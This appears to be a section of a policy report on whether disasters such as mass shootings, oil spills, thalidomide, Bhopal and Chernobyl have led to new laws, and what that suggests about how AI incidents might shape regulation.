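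Laws that no disaster prompted are easy to overlook. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many industries accepted rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents, but it also mentions the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which began federal certification in aviation. Industry leaders championed that law because they believed aviation would fall short of its commercial potential unless the federal government raised and maintained safety standards.

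Lists compiled before the outcome was known are more useful, and two of the sources on these cases contain one. Campbell, arguing for a drug law in 1937, pointed to earlier deaths and injuries from dinitrophenol, which also blinded people, from cinchophen, which destroyed the liver, and from thyroid and radium preparations. None of the four had led to a statute. They harmed scattered patients gradually, while the elixir killed its victims within about two months and under one brand name.

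Jones's list dates from the summer of 1989, when the oil bill could still have failed for an eighth time. It includes six large or notable spills before the *Exxon Valdez*. Three in the late 1960s led to a limited law in 1970, which made spillers liable for clean-up costs up to a ceiling. The three between 1976 and 1979 were followed by a fund for offshore drilling but no comprehensive law, though two of them were several times larger than the Alaskan spill. Jones was writing about the bill's history and did not try to list every spill, so the true proportion of failures was probably higher.

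## Statistical studies of whether disasters change the law

The lists by Campbell and Jones avoid the bias towards famous cases, but they are short. Economists and political scientists have compiled much longer ones that include every flood, shooting or earthquake above a certain size. They then compare what governments did afterwards with what they did at other times or in other places. These studies are the best evidence on how often a harmful event changes policy, although they are not about AI. The average effects are smaller than the famous cases suggest, and some are in an unexpected direction.

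### Whether disasters lead to more lawmaking

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest test, covering 85 countries. Its disaster data come from an international database that includes any event that killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Its policy data come from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 agreement under which governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 tasks, in areas such as early warning and preparedness. The study tested whether countries that had unusually frequent or severe disasters in 2007–2011, by their own historical standards, raised their scores more in 2011–2015.

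Most of the 85 countries reported some progress, but it had no general relation to the number of disasters, the deaths, the people affected or the economic losses. The weak relation that did appear was slightly negative. Countries varied a great deal. Chile and Japan both had losses several times their 30-year average, yet Chile reported the second-largest improvement and Japan reported none. Swaziland reported the largest improvement, after a period in which disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

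The main weakness is that governments graded themselves. Nohrstedt and colleagues checked the scores against published research for only two countries. The scale also measures general disaster planning, so a country can make a specific reform without changing its score. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, after the Fukushima accident, and its score stayed the same.

Counting bills and laws avoids that problem. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected the 20,409 firearm bills introduced and 3,199 firearm laws passed in American state legislatures from 1990 to 2014. They matched these to 169 mass shootings, defined as incidents with at least four people killed, at least three of them unrelated to the gunman, and no link to gangs or other crime. They then compared the change in a state's lawmaking in the year after a shooting with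 the change in other states over the same period. This comparison works only if the shootings are close to random, and of the 32 state characteristics they tested, only unemployment predicted the shootings.

A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state by about 15 per cent, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death in a mass shooting raised the number by 2.3 per cent. Mass shootings account for only 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths, so legislators were not responding to the overall toll. The researchers estimate that one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as about 125 deaths in separate gun homicides. That ratio is very rough, because the estimated effect of ordinary homicides was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

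Most bills fail, though. The number of gun laws enacted rose by about 9 per cent after a mass shooting, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. A mass shooting reliably leads legislators to propose bills, but neither study shows that the average event changes the law.

The study of mass shootings probably understates their effect on bills. It compares states with one another, so it can't detect a reaction that happens in all of them at once. The 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut was one of the five most heavily covered shootings in the data, but any bills it prompted in the other 49 states count toward the baseline with which Connecticut is compared.

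### Which way the law moves

Luca and colleagues also hired people to read summaries of the enacted laws and judge whether each tightened or loosened gun control. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun control roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. The researchers found no significant effect on loosening laws where Democrats controlled the legislature, or on tightening laws under either party.

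This result may partly reflect the belief of many Republican voters that more guns in the right hands reduce gun crime. Supporters of gun rights were also better organised than their opponents during the study period, and more likely to write letters or give money. After a 2018 shooting at a Texas high school, the state expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry weapons. One Republican representative said that "what stops people with guns is other people with guns." In Kingdon's terms, both sides had proposals ready, and the side with a legislative majority passed its own.

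Several details qualify this result. The readers agreed on how to classify only 52 per cent of the laws, and after the researchers left out neutral and unclear ones, 37 per cent remained for the analysis of whether laws tightened or loosened gun control. The average state passed a loosening law only once every four years, so a doubling still amounts to very few laws. The finding on tightening laws is imprecise. For Democratic legislatures, the data are compatible with anything from about a quarter fewer such laws to a quarter more. Shootings that killed ten or more people did lead to more tightening laws under both parties, although this result depends on only 11 combinations of state and year.

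Public opinion near the shootings did not move in the same direction as Republican legislatures. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf 2021) found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where mass shootings happened. State legislators answer to a different set of voters, and to donors and activists. Yousaf got similar results by comparing successful mass shootings with failed ones, which suggests that failed attacks had little effect on how people voted. Near misses with AI may likewise do little to change politics.

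The pattern could also change as campaigners organise. Poliquin, a researcher on the shootings study, told the UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of stricter gun control were now better informed and more ready to promote specific policies when the issue made the news.

Votes in Congress after environmental disasters show a similar split. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, by the economist Matthew Kahn, uses House members' votes on 380 pieces of environmental legislation between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen of them followed from Three Mile Island, Love Canal, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the *Exxon Valdez*. Kahn compared each member's votes on those 15 with the same member's other environmental votes that year.

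On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on the votes that followed a disaster. Kahn attributes this to a difference in the bills. Their sponsors had taken the environmental side in about 73 per cent of their own votes, compared with 57 per cent for sponsors of other bills, so they were probably asking for more. When Kahn allowed for who the sponsor was, the 5.4-point difference almost disappeared. It seems that environmentalists raised their demands after a disaster and lost the votes of some colleagues who might have accepted a moderate bill.

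Voting also differed widely from the average, depending on the event and the member. Compared with their other votes that year, members were 15 points more likely to take the environmental side on bills linked to Love Canal and 27 points less likely on those linked to Chernobyl. Members who took no corporate donations moved towards the environmental side after disasters, while those who relied heavily on them moved away. The House voted in 1975 and again in 1987 on whether to make the nuclear industry bear more of the cost of an accident. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened between those votes. Of the roughly 130 members who took part in both votes, 25 switched from supporting greater liability to opposing it, while only five switched the other way.

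These results are about contested questions. The key votes came from the scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, which mostly left out measures that nearly everyone supported. The data therefore omit the House's lopsided 1989 vote for the oil bill and a 350–10 vote after Three Mile Island to spend more on resident inspectors at nuclear plants. If a disaster produced broad agreement, Kahn's method would probably miss it.

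### News coverage and luck

Similar events can get very different responses, partly because of what else is in the news. This is difficult to prove, because severe disasters attract both more coverage and more government action. Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* addresses the problem by looking at disasters that happened to occur during the Olympic Games or when other stories filled the evening television news. It covers 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, about a fifth of which received American relief. The Olympics do not make an earthquake less deadly, so if an earthquake during the Games is less likely to bring relief, the likely cause is the lack of coverage.

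Two storms in India illustrate the comparison. In May 1999, a storm killed a reported 278 people on the same day that a student in suburban Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. The American networks covered the shooting heavily and ignored the storm, and the victims got no American relief. A storm of similar size had struck about a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which made relief available.

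Across all the data, a disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 5 or 6 points less likely to receive relief. It needed three times as many deaths as a disaster on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster during the busiest periods for news needed about six times as many deaths as one during the quietest.

The effect of coverage itself depends heavily on the disaster. Averaged over all disasters, appearing on the news probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For borderline disasters, which the networks would cover only if little else was happening, it raised the chance by around 70 points, with a wide margin of error. Coverage mattered less at the extremes, since the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have brought relief whatever else was on television, and many small landslides would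 never have done so.

The main threat to this inference is that a major news story might distract officials directly, regardless of what the networks broadcast. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore repeated the analysis without the busiest third of news periods in each year and got a similar but less precise estimate. A more important limitation for legislation is that an ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 (later $50,000) within days, while a law usually takes months. By then, the Olympics are over and campaigners have had a chance to revive the story.

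News outlets also cover some kinds of harm more than others. For every person killed by a volcano, nearly 39,000 had to die in a food shortage for the disaster to have the same chance of appearing on American television news. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in newer data from 466 news sources in 123 countries, where earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received more foreign coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Slow, diffuse harm from AI would probably also receive less coverage, as drought does.

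Chance timing can also help an event get attention. A disaster was about 7 per cent more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type, on another continent, in the previous three days. This supports Kingdon's view that a focusing event has more effect when other events accompany it. An AI accident that would normally get a paragraph could become a major story if it happened the week after a similar one.

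### Rewards for relief and for prevention

Even when politicians respond to a disaster, they have a reason to prefer some responses to others. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in 3,141 American counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training, and compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for nationwide changes.

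Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but did not respond to spending on preparedness. Yet the researchers estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. They suggest that voters may respond more to relief because it mostly reaches people as direct payments, while preparedness pays for things that everyone shares. They also suggest that people have trouble noticing a flood that didn't happen, and that the benefits of preparedness may arrive after the president who paid for it has left office.

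The result is harder to interpret because the administration chooses where the money goes. Healy and Malhotra cite earlier research that attributed nearly half of federal disaster relief to political considerations. If a president sent relief to counties that were already moving towards the president's party, the money would look more effective at winning votes than it was. Comparing a county with itself over time controls for its permanent features, but not for political targeting that changes over the same period.

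If the finding is right, politicians facing an AI disaster would gain more from compensating its victims than from funding inspectors who might prevent the next one. The American response to COVID-19 fits that pattern. But the study measured spending, which is somewhat different from regulation. A ban or a new duty on companies costs the government little, and a politician can announce it at a press conference with the victims' families. Voters may notice such a preventive law more than they notice a flood wall.

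### Why small averages can hide large effects

The average effect in these studies is near zero, but that can happen in several ways, most of which allow single disasters to have large effects.

Most events in a complete count are small. The hazards database lists a flood that affected 100 people alongside the tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident, and nobody would expect the flood to change national policy. Including such events keeps the count unbiased, but the average then describes a typical event rather than a major one. The results for shootings with ten or more deaths and for borderline disasters on the evening news both suggest that the effects are concentrated in a minority of cases.

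Opposite responses can also cancel out. If three in every hundred incidents led to a stricter law and three to a looser one, the average change in strictness would be zero even though six laws had changed. Something like this happened with guns, and with the votes on Love Canal and Chernobyl.

A tiny shift in opinion can decide a close vote. In December 1985, a year after the gas leak at Bhopal, the House voted 212 to 211 to make companies report their emissions of highly dangerous chemicals. That vote created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that still exists. If Bhopal changed one member's mind, it decided the outcome, but no statistical study could detect an effect that small.

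This means that a randomly chosen AI incident probably has a very low chance of changing the law, while the most shocking incident in a given year could have a much better chance. The first AI incident to drive regulation will almost certainly be unusual, so the averages are weak evidence about when it will happen. They are better evidence against assuming that any particular incident will lead to regulation.

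The studies also show that whether an incident will lead to a law and whether that law will restrict AI need separate forecasts. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, one legislature might limit access to the most capable models, while another might relax its rules so that banks and hospitals could use the same models for defence. Each could sincerely call its law a safety measure. Which kind of law passed would depend largely on who held the majority and which proposals they already liked.

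### How far guns and floods resemble AI

The results on news coverage probably apply best to AI, because they depend more on the limited time of journalists and officials than on the type of hazard. Their main weakness is that they are old. In 1968 most Americans got their national news from three television networks, and other news could easily crowd a story out of a half-hour evening broadcast. People now find stories in many more places, although newer international data still show a preference for sudden and deadly events.

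The gun results are harder to apply to AI. Both American parties had firm positions on guns long before most of the shootings in the data, and they mainly responded to each shooting by acting on those positions. Where parties have not yet settled their views on AI, an incident could still influence which side they take, and the response might be less predictable than for guns. If AI becomes a partisan issue, the gun results will be a better guide, and they suggest that incidents would push states further apart.

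Floods and earthquakes also differ from AI in that nobody makes them. A government can respond to a flood by building defences or moving people, but there is usually no manufacturer to regulate. An AI incident will normally involve an identifiable company, and the older technology cases with new statutes all had a visible culprit, among other shared features. An AI incident may therefore affect policy more than the lack of any general association between natural hazards and policy suggests.

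This research would also be hard to repeat with AI. A shooting happens in one state, which leaves 49 others for comparison. A chatbot has users everywhere, and a serious incident would be news in every legislature on the same day. Researchers could count the bills that followed, but they would have no unaffected group to compare them with. Many legislatures are already considering AI bills, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count some bills that were coming anyway as effects of the incident.

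## How the kind of incident shaped the rules written after it

After mass shootings, Republican legislatures loosened their gun laws, so knowing that an incident will lead to a law is not enough to predict what the law will do. In fields other than AI, a law's content has depended on which cause people blamed, which proposal was already drafted, which agency was already in charge, and whether the harm crossed a border. These factors often favor different rules, and a common result is a rule that would not have prevented the incident that led to it.

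### Blame and causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in Political Science Quarterly (1989) that people compete to have their explanation of a problem accepted, because whoever is blamed usually has to pay for the remedy. Stone calls these explanations "causal stories" and sorts them by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists the four types. The last column below adds the remedies that each story most naturally supports, which are not part of Stone's scheme.

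| Causal story | Who acted | Was the result intended? | Remedy it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody; nature or bad luck | No | Relief for victims |
| Intentional | Someone, knowing the harm | Yes | Punishment or a ban |
| Inadvertent | Someone, through ignorance or carelessness | No | Information, training, safety standards |
| Mechanical | A machine, or people following a routine | Yes, by whoever designed it | Duties on the designer |

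The textbook's examples of accidental causes include fires and hurricanes, and its examples of intentional causes include companies that put profits ahead of pollution control. Campaigners usually argue that a problem was not accidental, while the people they accuse argue that it was, or blame someone else.

The rules written after an incident can depend on what gets blamed for it. After the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, Soviet officials at first blamed the operators for breaking the rules, which suggested a need for better training and discipline. Later reviews put more weight on the reactor's design, which meant expensive changes to every reactor of the same type. After an AI incident, a developer will often prefer to blame the person who misused the product, which points towards criminal penalties. The victim's lawyers will prefer to blame the design,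 which points towards duties on developers.

### Thalidomide and the proof that drugs work

Thalidomide was a sedative that the West German company Grünenthal began selling in 1957. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and around 10,000 children worldwide were born with missing or shortened limbs and other injuries. The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept sending the application back until Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany in November 1961. But the American company applying to sell it had already given about 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand doctors for what it described as clinical trials, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births in the country.

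For American lawmakers, thalidomide was therefore closer to a near miss than a disaster, and the FDA had prevented the disaster with the power Congress gave it after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. The 1962 drug amendments tightened the safety rules by ending the system under which a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time, and they made researchers obtain patients' consent. But the most far-reaching provision required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked, which would not have stopped thalidomide because it was an effective sedative.

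The efficacy rule came from a dispute about prices. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and thought companies charged too much for trivial variations on old medicines. His 1961 bill would have required proof of efficacy and limited drug patents. By June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had stripped out much of it. Then the *Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page on 15 July, and newspapers printed photographs of the European children. Both chambers passed a strengthened bill without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

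Congress never passed the part of Kefauver's draft that mattered most to him, the limits on patents. The scandal helped the parts of the bill that looked like protection for patients, but not the parts about money. A policy entrepreneur with a broad AI bill ready should probably expect the incident to determine which sections pass in the same way.

A rule that does not fit the incident may still be useful. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about a thousand products ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973, however, that the 1962 amendments had greatly reduced the number of new drugs and that patients had lost more than they gained. Economists have argued about that estimate ever since.

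### The *Titanic*, lifeboats and the *Eastland*

The *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. It carried about 2,200 people and had lifeboat places for 1,178, which was more than British rules required. Those rules dated from the 1890s, when the largest liners were less than a third of the *Titanic*'s size.

The Titanic disaster had a simple explanation, and the remedy followed directly from it. In January 1914, governments meeting in London signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which required a lifeboat place for everyone on board, a continuous radio watch and an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. The First World War kept the convention from taking effect as planned. In the United States, lifeboat requirements became part of the Seamen's Act of March 1915. Most of that Act concerned sailors' working conditions and their right to leave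 a ship in port, for which the union leader Andrew Furuseth had campaigned for about two decades. Even a disaster that led directly to new safety rules therefore also helped to pass an older proposal.

During the debate, a manager of a Great Lakes shipping company warned Congress that some shallow lake steamers would "turn turtle" if they had to carry so much extra weight on their upper decks. In July 1915, the owners of the excursion steamer *Eastland* added three lifeboats and six rafts. On 24 July, the ship rolled over beside its dock in Chicago with about 2,500 people on board, most of them going to a company picnic, and 844 people died.

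The extra weight of the lifeboats probably mattered, but only because the *Eastland* was already dangerous. The historian George Hilton argued in a 1995 book that the weight was enough to tip a ship with almost no margin of stability, but there is a good case for putting more of the blame on other causes. The ship had nearly capsized in 1904 and had listed badly on other occasions. Its owners had also laid concrete flooring, and the crew managed the ballast water largely by feel. A federal court eventually blamed the engineer's handling of the ballast. The Seamen's Act had not yet come into force for American ships, and the owners had a commercial reason to install the additional boats, which allowed them to raise the ship's licensed capacity from 2,183 to 2,500.

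The flaw in the rule itself is clearer. Lifeboats for everyone made sense on an ocean liner, which could sink slowly and hours from help. The *Eastland* rolled over within minutes, a few metres from land, and its lifeboats were useless to the passengers. Lawmakers had drawn the right lesson from one type of ship but applied it to others with different weaknesses. An AI law could repeat the mistake if, for instance, it imposed a safeguard designed for companion chatbots on medical software.

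### Bhopal and the publication of chemical hazards

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas that killed several thousand people. An Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while its critics blamed cost-cutting and broken safety equipment.

The Bhopal leak hurt nobody in the United States, but Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 that plant leaked a different toxic mixture, and about 135 people went to hospital. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists "proximity" among the factors that lead to significant rather than cosmetic regulation, and the term covers similar technology and institutions as well as distance. By that measure, Bhopal was close to West Virginia even before the 1985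 leak, which made that harder to dispute.

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. It required companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they kept and to report any dangerous release, and it required local committees to plan for emergencies. The Act also set up the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register of factory emissions, but it did not require companies to build or run their plants more safely.

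Part of the reason is that Americans saw a lack of information as a cause of the harm at Bhopal. People living near the plant had not known what was inside it, and doctors had not known how to treat them, so disclosure seemed to be the remedy. The proposal was also ready, since unions and environmental groups had won right-to-know laws in Philadelphia and in states such as New Jersey. Federal rules to prevent chemical accidents took longer. Congress ordered them in 1990, a year after an explosion at a Phillips plant in Texas killed 23 workers.

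India responded to the same leak with the Environment (Protection) Act 1986, which gave the central government broad powers to set standards and shut down plants. India had no comparable general statute before then. The United States already had a large environmental agency, and Congress attached the disclosure rules to a toxic waste law it was already renewing.

Like the efficacy rule for drugs, the Toxics Release Inventory was only loosely connected to the incident that prompted it, because it mostly recorded routine pollution rather than accidents. Reported emissions still fell by nearly half over the next decade or so, although some of the decrease came from changes in how companies counted.

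### Similar dog attacks, different laws

Unlike Bhopal, which was one enormous event, dog attacks are small and much alike, so it is easier to see what else affects the law. *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies* (Lodge and Hood, 2002) compared several West European countries and found that even a single bite could confront ministers with a "forced choice" in the right political conditions. The crisis might temporarily remove the usual obstacles to a new policy, but institutions still shaped which policy emerged.

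In Britain, dogs attacked several people in early 1991, including a six-year-old girl who was mauled in Bradford. That summer Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act, which banned four types of dog throughout Great Britain, including the pit bull terrier. Most of the Act came into force on 12 August. In Germany, two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in Hamburg in June 2000, and Hamburg issued emergency rules within days. The German states are responsible for public order, so the other states wrote their own rules, with different lists of breeds. The federal government concentrated on matters within its powers, such as imports.

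A national law passed quickly was not necessarily better. According to *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025), the High Court described the British Act in 2008 as "a notoriously ill-conceived statute", and Parliament amended it in 1997 and 2014. Yet when another series of fatal attacks began in the 2020s, the government added a fifth type, the XL bully, to the list. The Act already let ministers do that by order, so adding a type was the easiest response to a new attack.

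After an AI incident, a government that already has a list of banned uses or a licensing scheme for AI will probably extend it before designing anything new. A federal country may end up with several incompatible sets of rules instead of the single law a centralised country would pass.

### Sorting crises by type

*Policy Shock* (2017), a volume edited at Duke University, is the most ambitious attempt at a general theory of which kinds of crisis lead to which kinds of rule. It covers responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. These responses varied widely, from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to new disclosure duties, stricter standards and reorganised agencies.

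*Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), a presentation of the project, lists features of a crisis alongside possible responses. The features include the number of people harmed, whether there is an identifiable victim or villain, how surprising the event was and whether it happened repeatedly. The responses include replacing officials, raising penalties, funding research and leaving more to insurers. Wiener also notes that the same event may cause more scandal in a safer society, because people compare it with the risk they are used to.

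Balleisen lists several factors that separate significant from cosmetic change. The first is how much a government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked, which fits thalidomide and the *Exxon Valdez*. Others include sympathetic victims, an effective narrative and a series of similar events. Balleisen notes that the process often takes a decade or more, partly because finding out what happened takes so long.

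Both lists are sensible, but neither weights its items or pairs a specific crisis with a specific rule. In the concluding chapter of *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) also acknowledge that the editors chose cases in which some regulatory change typically did follow a crisis, so the volume can help to explain the type of change but not its likelihood. They cite the American programme of 1990 to reduce acid rain as a major rule that needed no crisis.

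Bills already in committee are a better guide to a law's content than the kind of incident that precedes it. Kefauver's bill and the state right-to-know laws both predated the events that brought them success. The incident has more influence on which parts of a proposal survive, and sometimes, as with lifeboats, its cause is so obvious that lawmakers can base a rule directly on it.

### Whether crises produce bad laws

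If lawmakers use crises to pass whatever proposals already exist, a crisis may be a bad time to legislate. The best-known advocate of this view is Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale. Her paper *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) examines the law that Congress passed after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used fraudulent accounts to hide its financial condition, and some executives had enriched themselves through deals with the company. The House passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate acted only after a scandal at the telecoms company WorldCom that summer. By then, midterm elections were approaching and only 20 per cent of Americans had much confidence in big business, down from an average of 29 per cent over the previous five years.

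Romano concentrates on four provisions, which required audit committees made up of independent directors, restricted the other services a company could buy from its auditor, banned company loans to executives, and made executives personally certify the accounts. Romano calls these "recycled ideas" and says that reformers had wanted several of them long before Enron. Romano accepts that recycling is normal in Congress, but makes the more serious charge that Congress ignored existing research, which had mostly found that such measures did little for investors. *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005), a condensed version of the paper, reports that no study of audit committees and company performance had found that independence made a difference. The loan ban received even less scrutiny. Both chambers' bills had only required companies to disclose such loans until the Senate adopted the ban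 as an amendment, without debate.

Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, makes similar complaints about the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the financial crisis of 2007–2010. In Romano's view, the Act did not deal with runs on "shadow banks", which do much of what banks do but are less regulated, or with the government-sponsored companies that guaranteed mortgages. It did make manufacturers disclose whether they used minerals from conflict zones. Romano proposes sunset clauses, under which a crisis law would expire after a few years unless Congress, knowing more by then, voted to keep it.

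John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks this compares crisis laws with an alternative that does not exist. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) argues that financial firms get their way in normal times because they are organised and rich, while investors are numerous and scattered. A crisis temporarily makes it worthwhile for a politician to organise the investors, so a government that waited for calm would usually pass nothing. Coffee concedes that reform laws contain flaws, but says that the industry soon gets rid of them, along with much of the rest. Regulators write weak rules, enforcement slackens and legislators eventually cut the law back, in a cycle Coffee calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". If this cycle is real, a sunset clause would give the industry a set date on which to get rid of whatever remained of the law.

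The key question is whether crisis laws last. Romano argues that they do, because repeal is as hard as enactment in the American system and because large firms come to like complex rules that keep out smaller competitors. The head of Goldman Sachs once described regulation as "a bit of a moat" around its business. Coffee expects them to erode. Dodd-Frank gives each view some support. By July 2014, regulators had missed 45 per cent of the deadlines it set. Romano takes the delay partly as evidence of bad drafting, but Coffee's theory also predicts it. Most of the statute survived, but Coffee (2018) observes that American policy had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012, and that the rollback had reached bank stress tests, possibly the Act's most useful provision.

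Romano later tested part of the theory in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2024), using 25 important banking laws from 1927 to 2010. She classes ten of them as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end. Those periods cover about a quarter of the years but produced 40 per cent of the laws, more than one would expect by chance. The crisis-driven laws also contained more regulation than the others and led to more of it afterwards, though one of the three crises had much less effect than the other two.

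These results support a weaker claim than Romano's original one. In the 2014 paper, Romano said that major financial laws were "invariably" responses to crises, but 15 of these 25 were not. Romano also acknowledges that the amount of regulation in a law doesn't indicate whether the law is any good. A follow-up paper, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, finds that the crisis laws tended to come from more liberal Congresses, so some of the difference may be due to who was in power, much as it was with guns.

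Other scholars dispute the description of crisis lawmaking itself. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major American laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that policy entrepreneurs rarely got their ideas through without substantial changes. It also finds that many kinds of event could start the process, including a close election and a huge bank merger, and calls it nearly impossible to predict which would. In *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006) concedes that Sarbanes-Oxley showed "uneven craftsmanship" but argues that it seemed to have improved corporate governance, though the balance of costs and benefits remained unsettled.

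Romano's point about ignored evidence is stronger than the one about recycled proposals. An old rule that fits the incident badly can still do some good, as the drug and chemical laws did, but legislators in a hurry are unlikely to check whether it will. That matters for AI because many of the available proposals have no track record, and the technology they cover may have changed by the time they take effect. Sunset clauses therefore look more attractive for AI than for banking, even if Coffee is right about who would turn up to the renewal vote.

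### Chernobyl and the conditions for a treaty

National rules offer limited protection against harm that comes from abroad. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only under pressure. On 26 September, governments adopted two binding conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One required countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that might affect others, and the other set up a system for requesting and providing help.

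Several conditions helped. The harm had crossed borders, and its source was clear. An international body with technical and legal staff, the IAEA, already existed, and the Soviet Union was a member. Much of the text already existed too, in voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance that the IAEA had published in 1984 and 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev was also promoting greater openness, and an embarrassed Soviet government had reasons to look cooperative.

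Chernobyl had all of these, so it cannot show by itself which were necessary. Other cases help a little. Three Mile Island sent no dangerous radiation abroad and led to no treaty, only to more voluntary work by the IAEA. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, a clear source and the same agency to convene talks, but it produced a non-binding action plan. It did little damage in other countries, and the duty to notify them already existed. COVID-19 crossed every border, but its origin was disputed, and governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement. Harm to other countries may be close to necessary for a quick treaty, but it is plainly not sufficient.

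Chatham House, a research institute in London, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2026. Its study of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 identifies four factors that affect whether a crisis improves governance: how people frame it, whether someone has recognised authority to act, whether institutions offer a route to a decision, and whether the main actors' incentives align. According to the study, the events most likely to produce lasting results involve an undeniable problem, harm all major powers equally, fall in a sector with respected experts, and occur where governments already have ways to coordinate.

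Chernobyl fits most of that description, except that the harm was unequal. Fallout damaged the Soviet Union and parts of Europe far more than it did the United States or Japan. Everyone could also blame one government, which Chatham House considers an obstacle in the case of COVID-19. Blame may hinder negotiations less when the accused government accepts the facts, as the Soviet Union eventually did. Equal harm might also be too strict a requirement. Every country with reactors could imagine having the next accident, and their neighbors could imagine being downwind, so they shared an interest in notification even though they had not suffered equally.

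The treaties were quick partly because they required so little. Neither set rules for building or running reactors. Such rules would have been expensive to follow, and governments regarded the matter as their own business. A convention on nuclear safety followed only in 1994, and it relied on countries reviewing one another's reports. Chemical weapons had a similar history. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco describes how the gas attacks of the First World War led to a 1925 ban on use that did not cover stockpiling. Governments did not ban possession and back the ban with inspections until 1993.

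WannaCry is closer to what a serious AI-assisted attack might look like. The malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but very little new international governance followed. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency either. If an AI incident damaged several countries at once, they would probably find it easiest to agree on a duty to warn one another about the next one. Limits on how companies build their models would probably come much later, if at all.

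## Experiments and surveys on which incidents alarm people

The alarm after an accident is often out of proportion to the harm. Three Mile Island dominated the news although it killed no one, while few people ever heard of the Therac-25 deaths. Psychologists have studied this mismatch since the 1970s, and their findings give some idea of which AI incidents would frighten people most. There is less direct evidence about AI. Pollsters and campaigners have asked thousands of people about AI risks, but nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing one kind of AI incident with another.

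### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on many characteristics. In *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic reported that two dimensions accounted for most of the differences in the ratings, and that nuclear power scored high on both. The first is dread, which combines a feeling of having no control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

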